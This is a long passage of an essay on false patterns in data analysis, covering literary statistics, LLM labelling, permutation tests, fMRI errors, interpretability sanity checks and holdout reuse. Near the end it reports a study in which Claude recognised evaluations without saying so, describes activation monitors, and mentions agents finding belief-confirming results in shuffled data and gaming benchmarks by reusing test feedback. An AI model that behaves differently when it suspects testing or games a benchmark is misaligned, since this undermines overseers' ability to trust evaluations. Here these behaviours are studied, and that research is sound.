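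Long and So are right about the model's accuracy, which Da's test didn't measure. Finding out whether the style remains recognisable would require refitting the model and scoring it on passages not used to fit it. Da's test is more relevant to the literary interpretation, because a critic who reads the ratio as a sign of rich, varied vocabulary should worry if the effect depends on which common words are counted.

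Da also tested another of Long and So's models on different texts. The model was a classifier trained to tell English-language haiku from other poems, and Da reported that it misclassified English translations of Chinese couplets, and Japanese poems older than the haiku, as haiku. Long and So objected that these poems have no place in the history of the English haiku. That is a fair complaint about accuracy within their own collection, but the mistakes still suggest that the classifier relies on brevity and shared keywords, so its success doesn't show that it has captured what makes a poem a haiku.

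### Rescaling a map of Augustine's *Confessions*

Andrew Piper's 2015 article about conversion and the language of novels began with Augustine's *Confessions*. *Textual Similarity*, a teaching notebook, rebuilds his analysis and explains the steps. The analysis turns each of the work's thirteen books into a list of word frequencies, with stopwords removed, and treats each list as a point in a space with one dimension per word. The straight-line distance between two points measures how much the books differ. A program then flattens the space into a map. A clustering test put Books 11 and 12 in one group and the other eleven books in another.

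Da objected that Piper had not scaled the word frequencies. If a common word makes up 1% of one book and 2% of another, and a rare word makes up 0.01% and 0.02%, both double, but the common word's difference is a hundred times as large and dominates the distance between the books. Scaling divides each word's frequencies by their standard deviation, so that the two words count equally. Da's scaled maps looked very different from Piper's.

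Schmidt looked up the textbook Da had cited (and attributed to the wrong author) and found that it leaves scaling to the researcher when all the variables have the same units, as word frequencies do. A few common words can decide the result if the frequencies aren't scaled, but scaling can let the many words that occur only once or twice swamp the rest. Da had changed more than the scaling. She had also tried to reduce Latin words to their stems, but judging by the code she posted, her program applied the rules for nouns to every word and deleted "cum", "te" and "me".

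Schmidt then redrew the map with and without Da's scaling. He had expected the scaling to explain the difference, but wrote that the result looked more or less like Piper's original. Under the second picture he added, "Or maybe it looks completely unlike it!" Nobody had said beforehand how similar two maps must be to count as the same, so a rerun could not settle whether they matched.

The clusters can at least be tested by counting. There are 78 ways to pick two books out of thirteen. If a book's position had nothing to do with its vocabulary, the odd pair would both fall among the last three books in 3 of the 78 cases, or 3.8%. The chance rises to 7.7% for the last four books and 12.8% for the last five, which come after the conversion scene in Book 8. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on where "late" begins, and thirteen books are too few to make up for such a loose definition.

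### From fourteen articles to a whole field

Piper objected mainly to how Da selected her evidence. The Open Science Collaboration, which tried to replicate psychology experiments, had drawn 100 studies from three journals in one year and set criteria for failure, whereas Da picked fourteen articles from different years and journals and judged them by different criteria. Jannidis (2019), in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, quotes Da's reasons for choosing them, which were that the articles were prominent and representative and that their authors were willing to share data or code.

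Jannidis also thinks the sample is far too small for a field whose bibliography lists more than 3,400 entries. But how the articles were chosen matters more than how many there were. If one article in five were sound, fourteen chosen at random would all be bad only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). Fourteen failures in a random sample would therefore be strong evidence against the field, but in a hand-picked sample they are weak evidence about the rest of it. Herrmann, Bories and colleagues (2019), in *Response by the Special Interest Group on Digital Literary Stylistics*, add that Da ignored work from outside North America. Not everything she discussed failed, either. Martin Eve, in *digital ways of looking* (2019), noted with relief that she had called his work an "exemplary case".

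The shifting criteria seem to me the more serious problem. A critic who can change the stopwords in one study, the scaling in another and the test texts in a third has forking paths too, and can keep trying changes until a result fails to hold up. McKay and colleagues reduced this risk by also publishing the variations that made the Bible code look stronger.

Underwood complained that Da had misdescribed the work she criticised. She had told him to compare detective stories with other books of the same date, which he had already done. Da conceded this in the forum, and apologised to another scholar, Hugh Craig, for attributing to him the idea that Marlowe wrote parts of late Shakespeare plays after Marlowe's own death. She stood by her view that Underwood's measure, the consistency of 10,000 common words, was too narrow to test theories about how genres change.

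Critics also seized on Da's mistaken statement that statistics "automatically assumes" there is no difference 95% of the time. A 5% threshold means only that the test will give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and Da corrected the sentence. Piper's own explanation in the same forum, that researchers who conclude there is a difference will be mistaken 5% of the time, was also wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 words really differ, and the test catches 80 of them. It will also flag about 45 of the other 900, so about 45 of its 125 discoveries, or 36%, will be mistakes.

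Da's slip doesn't affect the three reruns, because none of them depends on a p-value. It matters more for her treatment of Matthew Jockers and Gabi Kirilloff, who studied the verbs that novelists use with "he" and "she". Da called theirs a null result and pointed out that 5% of features will be significant automatically. Schmidt ran a test with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and 81% of the words passed. Da also reported that the differences were tiny, between 0.031% and 0.307%. Schmidt couldn't tell what those figures measured. If they are percentage points, the relative differences could still be large. A verb that makes up 0.04% of the verbs used with one pronoun and 0.01% of those used with the other is four times as common with the first, though the difference is only 0.03 points.

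Jannidis argues that mistakes in particular studies can't show that counting words never works for literature, so even flawless reruns would not have proved Da's broadest claim. He also noticed that her claim had shifted after the article, where she said the studies either showed nothing or were wrong. She allowed in the forum that some were statistically rigorous but said they did not address "an interesting question", which rerunning an analysis can't test.

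### Exploring without a hypothesis

Mark Algee-Hewitt, who directs the Stanford Literary Lab, rejected the search for failed hypothesis tests altogether. Much of the work Da criticised was exploratory data analysis, in which researchers visualise data to find patterns worth investigating. The statistician John Tukey founded this tradition in the 1970s. Algee-Hewitt and Piper had rearranged a collection of texts by how closely their language resembled that of Goethe's *Werther*. Algee-Hewitt said that the arrangement prompts new readings, and that calling it right or wrong is a category error.

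Da replied in the Critical Inquiry forum that anyone who interprets numbers needs statistics, and that she does not rank confirmatory work above exploratory work. She argued that a tool that lacks the power to detect something, or fits its material too closely, can't be used to explore it either. In her printed response, Da (2020) also complained about weak arguments that borrow the language of several disciplines, so that nobody is in a position to object. Underwood, in a response published the same year, credited her with trying to criticise the field on its own mathematical terms.

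Both positions are partly right. A map may lead a critic to an overlooked passage, and the critic's reading of that passage can be excellent even if the map is unstable. But the map then does not support the reading. If Algee-Hewitt or anyone else wants to say that *Werther* affected later writing, they are using the pattern as evidence, and readers may fairly ask whether it would still appear in another analysis. Algee-Hewitt's experience shows how easily people confuse a pattern that prompts a reading with one that supports it. He once presented the same reading of an eighteenth-century poem twice, first without the graph that had inspired it and then with the graph. The first audience was mildly positive and the second was sharply divided.

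Katherine Bode, who took part in the forum, later described the debate as stuck, with little sign that either side was persuading the other.

### Measuring stability and meaning

Other researchers had begun to measure the instability that Da and her critics were arguing about. In 2018 Maria Antoniak and David Mimno tested word embeddings, which give each word a position in space so that words from similar contexts lie close together. Historians and critics often read a word's nearest neighbours as evidence of what it meant to a community. Antoniak and Mimno trained several kinds of embedding repeatedly on collections including court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. They kept the documents the same in some runs, shuffled their order in others, and used bootstrap samples in the rest, drawing documents at random with replacement. A bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the documents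 on average, a much harsher test than Da's 1%. The lists of neighbours often changed, especially in small collections, so Antoniak and Mimno advised researchers to average over many bootstrap samples instead of trusting one model.

In 2009 Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the word-intrusion test, which measures whether a topic makes sense to people. A person sees five probable words from one topic and an intruder from another, such as "ship, captain, deck, sail, divorce, harbour", and tries to pick the intruder. Someone guessing at random would be right one time in six, so a much higher success rate shows that people find the topic coherent. They also found that models that better predicted unseen text sometimes had topics that made less sense to people.

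A coherent topic can still have the wrong name. "Ship", "captain" and "deck" would easily pass a test of coherence, but in a collection that includes science fiction, the topic may have little to do with the sea. Schmidt made a similar point about historical change in *Words Alone*, questioning the assumption that a topic means the same thing in different kinds of document.

In 2022, Alexander Hoyle and colleagues found that topic models using neural networks were less stable than an older method and matched human-made categories less well. Automated coherence scores are a weak substitute for human judges, since they can be higher for one model when the judges see no difference. The same year, Luwei Ying, Jacob Montgomery and Brandon Stewart reported that political scientists who used topics as measurements rarely validated them thoroughly. Ying and colleagues designed tasks in which crowdworkers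 check whether a researcher's labels fit the documents.

### When a language model does the labelling

Many researchers now skip the topics and ask a large language model (LLM) to sort texts into categories that the researchers have defined and named in advance. According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), LLMs match or beat crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks. But researchers still have to choose a model and write a prompt.

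In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt affects a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 models produce about 13 million labels under different prompts. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one group of texts contains more of some category than another, and compared the conclusions with those based on human labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels showed an effect that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed an effect of the wrong direction or size.

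When researchers acted in good faith, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Someone who wanted a particular result could make almost anything statistically significant with a few paraphrases of the prompt. Baumann and colleagues found less risk with more accurate models, but still some with the best ones. The 31% figure is for models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

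A model can be highly accurate and still produce a false finding. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, and 20% of each group's posts are hostile. A model flags every hostile post, but also flags 5% of the harmless posts from the first group and 10% from the second, perhaps because it misreads the second group's slang. It classifies 94% of the posts correctly. Yet it puts the hostility rates at 24% and 28%, and a standard test gives p ≈ 0.04 for a difference that doesn't exist. More data would make the false difference look more certain, and with 10,000 posts per group, the p-value would be far below one in a million.

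Models also make different mistakes. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on six sets of labelled tweets, using four styles of prompt. Zephyr labelled 73% of offensive tweets harmless, while Mistral labelled 60% of harmless tweets hate speech. All three models underestimated opposition to abortion, by 24 to 40 percentage points, and no style of prompt fixed the errors across models. These models are far weaker than current ones, but *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) also found persistent disagreement among frontier models. It points out that choosing a model means choosing a pattern of errors, which will bias the results if the errors are related to the groups under study.

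Human labels can correct much of this if they cover a random sample of the texts. In the example with 10,000 posts per group, an analyst could label 500 from each by hand. The model's hostility rate in those samples would exceed the human rate by about 4 points in one group and 8 in the other, and subtracting the excess would bring both estimates back to about 20%. The correction adds sampling error, so the estimated difference between the groups would typically be off by about 1.6 points. With the 1,000 hand labels alone, it would be off by about 2.5 points, so the machine labels still improve the estimate.

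*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes more general versions of this idea. Some correct the labels by modelling how they relate to human labels, and others adjust the final estimate. Baumann and colleagues tested such corrections and found a trade-off between false alarms and missed effects. On average, analysing 1,000 human labels alone was less risky than any approach that relied on an LLM. They advise researchers to put effort into collecting human labels before looking for a more sophisticated model. When a study does need an LLM, they recommend using human labels to choose the best model for that task.

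All of these repairs assume that the human labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues made this assumption more plausible by removing texts on which the human annotators disagreed, but those are often the ironic or ambiguous passages that literary critics care about most. For such texts, a larger hand-labelled sample would measure more precisely how often the model's labels differ from the annotators', but it would not show whether the annotators had read the passages well.

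## Running the search on data with nothing to find

Hand labels show how often a model errs, but nobody can supply them for many machine-discovered patterns. An overseer can still measure how much a search returns when there is nothing to find, by running it on null data, which is data built or shuffled so that the pattern cannot really be there. If the search returns about as much from null data as from the real data, its output is very weak evidence of anything.

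### Why large datasets always contain patterns

The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term apophenia in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. He was describing patients who saw connections for no reason and felt they were abnormally meaningful. The word now also covers ordinary mistakes, such as a gambler's belief that red is due. danah boyd and Kate Crawford applied it to data mining in 2012, warning that enormous datasets offer connections in every direction. Geoffrey Rockwell and Stéfan Sinclair, quoted by a member of the Humanist Discussion Group (2021), describe a machine equivalent in which, given enough data, something will always have the same statistical profile as the phenomenon under study.

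Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, proved that very large databases must contain regularities, wherever the data come from. They used Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure can get before some kind of order becomes unavoidable. For example, every row of nine black or white tiles contains three equally spaced tiles of the same colour. The eight-tile row WBBWWBBW has no such trio, but adding a ninth tile of either colour creates one, because white completes tiles 1, 5 and 9, and black completes tiles 3, 6 and 9. These trios are a small version of the equally spaced letters in the Bible code.

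The theorem is less useful for judging a particular finding. A row needs 1,132 tiles to guarantee six equally spaced tiles of one colour, and the required length grows very fast for longer patterns. The proof also shows only that some pattern must exist, not that the one the overseer is checking is spurious. To judge that pattern, the overseer has to measure what the search finds by chance in data of the same size as the real data.

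### How to run the check

Suppose a program compares 10,000 words in two large groups of novels, one from the 1920s and one from the 1950s, and reports that the use of 740 words changed. To check this, the overseer copies the data and randomly shuffles the decade labels among the novels. This removes any real link between words and decades but leaves the novels themselves unchanged. The overseer runs the entire search on many such copies, each shuffled separately, and counts the words reported each time. If the copies yield 510 words on average, chance alone could account for about 69% of the original list.

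The same runs give a p-value for the size of the list, as in any permutation test. If 3 of 999 copies yield at least 740 words, the p-value is (1 + 3) / (1 + 999) = 0.004. The 1 added to each count includes the real arrangement among the possible ones, so the p-value can never be zero.

The overseer needs to rerun the entire search, not just its last step. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman simulate 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 measurements that are pure noise. An analyst picks the 100 measurements that best match the classes and trains a classifier on those. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the samples and tests on the rest, puts the error rate at about 3%. The true rate is 50%. The estimate is too low because the analyst used all the samples, including those later used for testing,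 to pick the measurements. If an overseer shuffled the class labels after the measurements were picked, the error rate would rise to about 50%, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned something. Shuffling the labels first and then repeating the whole analysis would give about 3% again, which would expose the mistake.

In the 1994 Bible code experiment, researchers shuffled the dates only after someone had selected the names and spellings for the true pairing, and every shuffle reused that selection. If the selection depended on the results, it gave the true pairing an advantage that the shuffled pairings never had. A full rerun would have required an expert to compile a new list for each shuffle, which is impractical for a human. When an AI agent makes the choices, researchers can rerun the agent on the shuffled data too. Agents have found results in shuffled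 data that matched a belief they had been given.

### Which explanation the null data rule out

Null data test a finding only against the explanations built into them. Shuffling all the letters in a novel would produce gibberish, and almost any claim about English prose would fit the real novel better. Assigning decade labels to novels at random is a stricter test, but genre could still explain a finding that passes it. If the 1950s novels are mostly detective stories, the overseer can shuffle the labels only among novels of the same genre, so that each shuffled copy keeps the link between genre and decade.

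Sometimes this shows that the data can't answer the question. In the earlier example of eight novels and the word "grin", suppose all four novels from the 1920s are romances and all four from the 1950s are detective stories. Shuffling within genres can then only produce the original arrangement, so the p-value is 1 instead of 0.029, however large the gap. Nothing in these novels separates the effect of the decade from that of the genre.

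Shuffled copies also have to preserve the similarities between related data points. Ten novels by one author are not ten independent pieces of evidence about a decade, so their labels should move together. If the overseer shuffles them separately, results from the copies will vary too little, and the real result will look more unusual than it is.

### The false discovery rate

A list of 740 words can be useful even if a few are wrong, so the Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict standard that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

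Their method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times the rate the analyst will tolerate. With ten words and a tolerated rate of 5%, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no |
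| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.050 | no |

The analyst finds the last p-value within its threshold, here the fifth, and reports that word and every word above it. This includes the third word, even though its p-value exceeds its own threshold. The analyst would report six words without any correction and only two with Bonferroni.

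If none of the ten words had really changed, about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would have a p-value of 0.024 or less. The analyst reports five words, and 0.24 is 4.8% of five. The guarantee applies to the average over many such lists, so any one list can contain more false alarms.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent, and later work extended the proof to some kinds of related tests. A version that works however the tests are related divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.93, and would leave only the first word as a discovery. No version corrects for p-values that are too small because the analyst chose each test after seeing the data.

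### A dead salmon and three million brain analyses

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain called voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate test on each one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* notes that early studies commonly accepted any voxel with a p-value below 0.001. With 100,000 voxels, that threshold can produce about 100 false alarms even when there is no real effect to find.

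Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotions the people were feeling. At the 0.001 level, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared to respond, some of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the team controlled either the false discovery rate or the chance of any false alarm, no voxels remained, even at a lenient level of 0.25. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction for multiple comparisons.

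In the salmon study, uncorrected tests gave false positives and the standard corrections removed them. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested those corrections further. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, made up the timing of tasks nobody had performed, and ran about three million group analyses in the three most common software packages. If the corrections worked, about 5% of the analyses would report activity somewhere in the brain, but with some settings as many as 70% did.

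The trouble was with cluster tests. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* defines a cluster as a group of adjoining voxels that all pass a fixed threshold, and explains that the tests are based on the idea that noise is less likely to push several neighbours over the threshold together than one voxel alone. The software used assumptions about how similar neighbouring voxels are to decide how large a cluster must be to count as significant. In real scans the similarity extends further than these assumptions allowed, so noise produces larger clusters. Permutation tests, which need fewer assumptions, generally did much better, though not in every comparison of a single group against zero.

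The 2016 paper first said its results called some 40,000 studies into question. The team soon published a correction that replaced the number with a vaguer phrase and limited the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting.

Critics mostly accepted the simulations but disagreed about what they meant. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* points out that tests of a voxel's peak height had performed well, and that tests of cluster size failed only when researchers used a low threshold to form the clusters, a failure it calls well known and consistent with theory. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) showed that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans, a factor the 2016 paper had not examined.

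Scott Slotnick objected that resting-state scans aren't null data, since people daydream in scanners and their brains show organised activity. This would matter if the activity happened to follow the made-up tasks, for example because everyone reacts the same way to the start of a scan. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols replied in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), where they tried several types of event and varied the timing from person to person. They stood by their main conclusions and estimated that at least a tenth of fMRI studies had used the most problematic method. I think the critics are right that the failure was narrower than the headlines suggested, but a failure that theorists know about can still mislead the many researchers who use the default settings.

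### Picking the real plot out of a line-up

Null data can also test a person's impression of a graph. In 2009 Andreas Buja, Hadley Wickham and colleagues described the line-up, a method named after the police procedure. A computer draws 19 plots of null data and hides the plot of the real data among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data are no different from the null data, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

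The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what to look for. They can choose a plot because of a curve, a gap or a strange clump, since any of these could also have appeared by chance in the 19 null plots. Comparing against null plots accounts for this freedom, which a numerical correction can't do because nobody can count all the shapes a person might have found meaningful.

More viewers make the test more sensitive. The probability that at least three out of five would pick the real plot by chance is about 0.0012, provided they choose independently. But viewers who see the same 20 plots may all pick the same odd null plot, so it is better to give each viewer a new set of null plots. Buja and colleagues also proposed a training exercise in which people see only null plots. Most people are surprised by how much structure they see in them.

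A line-up could have helped with the disputed map of Augustine's *Confessions*. Researchers could make nineteen copies that keep the thirteen points in place but shuffle the book numbers, then ask viewers who didn't know the original to pick, from all twenty maps, the one in which the late books stand furthest apart. This would test whether the separation is more than chance, but not whether it has anything to do with conversion. A line-up works only for patterns that people can see once plotted, so it would not help with a network that detects sex in retinal photographs.

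### Searching for concepts in random networks

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI models. A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer of the model changes the list. People can't interpret these numbers just by reading them. A popular tool called a sparse autoencoder approximates each list x as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ, where the d's are entries in a large learned dictionary and nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, corresponds to a concept such as legal language or DNA.

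An autoencoder may produce tens of thousands of features, so researchers often ask another language model to describe each one from passages that activate it. They test the description by asking a model to predict from it which words in other passages activate the feature. A high score seems to show that the autoencoder has found a concept the original model learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models, which are transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the parameters with random numbers. They trained new autoencoders on the random networks and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each. For the largest model, the scores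 overlapped with those from the trained network.

In a separate control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but fed it fresh noise in place of each token, so that a word had no consistent representation. The scores fell to about chance, which shows that the procedure can return a negative result. The contrast also suggests why random networks pass. If "serendipity" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even random layers will turn it into a fairly consistent list. An autoencoder can then find a feature for that word, and a language model can easily describe it.

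The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In random networks they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks the features in later layers responded to a wider range. The gap between trained and random networks was also larger for small models, and earlier studies had found clear gaps for one-layer transformers and for networks that play chess. The experiment undermines the use of a high average score as proof that a model has learned the concepts described, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

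Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They either froze part of it at random values or let its dictionary entries turn by at most 37 degrees from a random start, and trained the rest on real language models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making precise edits to a model's knowledge. However, the 37-degree limit leaves the entries some room for learning.

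Their experiment with artificial data avoids this difficulty because they knew the correct answer. It showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. They built activations from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

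### What a random network cannot rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) turns such comparisons into a formal test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many randomised versions, then calculates the p-value with the formula used above for the novels. The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100.

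One such test used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing at every layer. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random versions of BERT. Beating a guess is therefore too easy a test, probably because words like "terrible" indicate the sentiment before the network does any processing. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did pull further ahead of the random versions.

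To test a probe that reads the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model, the team randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word representations. Those representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the end of the network with random layers but rose slightly with trained ones, and by the final layers the gap between the two was well beyond chance. Keeping the word representations let the team test what the layers add, whereas randomising everything would have tested whether the model contains any geographic information at all.

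An explanation that beats random networks still isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose a network sends a signal down two routes, A and B, and produces the same output if either arrives. One researcher explains the output by route A and another by route B. Each explanation predicts every output, and both would do better than chance. Only a new experiment, such as blocking A alone and finding the output unchanged, shows that A isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity a deeper problem than false alarms and say researchers should report all the explanations that fit.

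Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, but Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on probe complexity, are themselves statistical safeguards. Other researchers would judge an explanation by whether it is useful in practice. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic, but point out that a test of usefulness can also give false positives if nobody compares the result with a random baseline. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

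### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a tool that describes a language model's activations in ordinary sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train one copy of the model to turn activations into text and another to reconstruct the activations from that text. The training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic explains that nobody can check the descriptions directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

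On a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction, the tool reached 0.6–0.8. But as with the artificial features, an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Some descriptions contain false details, though usually on the right theme. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the tool may name a king who isn't in the text. Presumably the wrong king still helps the second copy get close to the original activation.

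Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for evidence other than the reconstruction score. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. In another experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, converted the difference into activations and added it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

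They also used the tool to detect cases where Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. The tool's descriptions referred to testing more often during evaluations than in real use, and less often after the team made the evaluations more realistic. Real use is somewhat like null data, since it indicates how often the tool reports a test when there is none. The match is imperfect because a model can mistake an ordinary request for a test, and the tool would then be right to report it.

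Anthropic has since moved further in this direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to seek a full account of how neural networks work, but now favours research that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people have less of it to read. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates cases in which models misbehaved, such as attacks on real computer systems, which often requires working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

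## Testing the pattern on new data and real outcomes

Running a search on null data shows how much it finds by chance, but a pattern that clearly exceeds chance in one dataset may still be absent from the next. A more direct test is to use the pattern to predict cases the search did not use and count how many predictions come true, which people can do without understanding the pattern.

### Why a holdout works

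Suppose the developers of a network that detects a patient's sex in retinal photographs set aside a random sample of 1,000 photographs as a holdout and score the finished network on them once. Like the result of an opinion poll, the score is rarely far off. By a standard inequality, if N predictors are tested on n cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score lies within √[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)] of the predictor's true accuracy. For one network, 1,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. For 1,000 networks it is only 7.3 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of N.

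The formula doesn't depend on how a network works or what information it uses, but does assume that the photographs are a random sample of the cases that matter and that the developers chose the networks without using the holdout. Leaks, unrepresentative samples and ordinary reuse of the holdout violate these assumptions.

### How repeated use wears out a holdout

If 1,000 useless predictors each answer 1,000 yes-or-no test cases by fair coin toss, each will get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The highest-scoring one will typically get about 55% right, which is 3.2 standard deviations above average. The 7.3-point margin allows for this problem, known as multiple comparisons.

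An analyst who sees the scores can get a much higher holdout score by combining the predictors. The analyst first reverses every answer from the predictors that scored below 50%, which raises the average score across all the predictors to about 51.3%. The analyst then takes a majority vote on each case. On average about 513 of the 1,000 votes are correct, again with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls about 0.8 standard deviations or more below that average, so it is right in about 79% of holdout cases. On fresh data the majority is right 50% of the time, because every vote is still a coin toss.

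Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a slightly weaker version of this attack in *The Ladder*. It drops the poor predictors instead of reversing them, and would score about 71% here. Blum and Hardt were worried about machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attack needs only those scores, not the answers or even the data. More submissions make it stronger. With 4,000 predictors, the version that reverses the poor ones would score about 95%.

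Correcting for 1,001 comparisons would not help, even though the vote is only the 1,001st predictor. Using the scores to decide which predictors to reverse means choosing from as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes, one for each combination of reversals. With N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the margin in the formula is 59 points, so even a score of 100% would prove nothing.

Analysts can make the same mistake without intending to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 cases, each with a random label and 10,000 measurements of pure noise, and set aside half the cases as a holdout. Their imaginary analyst kept only measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout, though no classifier could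 be expected to beat 50% on new cases. As in the simulation by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, the analyst had used the test data to help choose the measurements.

### Limiting what the holdout reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which a computer keeps hidden from the analyst. The analyst asks how well a pattern holds up, and the computer compares its average on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the computer returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the pattern passed. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. In the simulation, this method correctly showed that the classifier was close to chance. In a second simulation with 20 useful measurements, the analyst still found a good classifier.

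Each time the computer finds a mismatch, it uses up part of a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. An analyst who rarely overfits can ask a huge number of questions, but one who often does will soon need new data. By the theorem's constants, guaranteeing answers to 1,000 questions to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten mismatches, would take a holdout of about 70 million cases. Dwork and colleagues used only 10,000 because their settings were looser than the proof requires. Other researchers have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method with n cases can accurately answer many more than n² questions from a sufficiently hostile analyst.

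Blum and Hardt's leaderboard method, the Ladder, reveals less information by showing a new score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Coin-toss predictors rarely beat the previous best by that margin, so the attack gains little information from the scores. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

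The same idea can apply to AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep whichever changes score best on a benchmark. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tell the agent only which change, if any, they accepted. This limits what the agent can learn about the test cases, so they can count every possible sequence of decisions and apply a correction that covers them all. In their experiment, a language model could propose up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 reused test cases, one acceptance rule modelled on current systems accepted 429 changes over 30 runs, of which 89 (20.7%) did not help on separate data. Their own method accepted about 96 changes, all of which helped.

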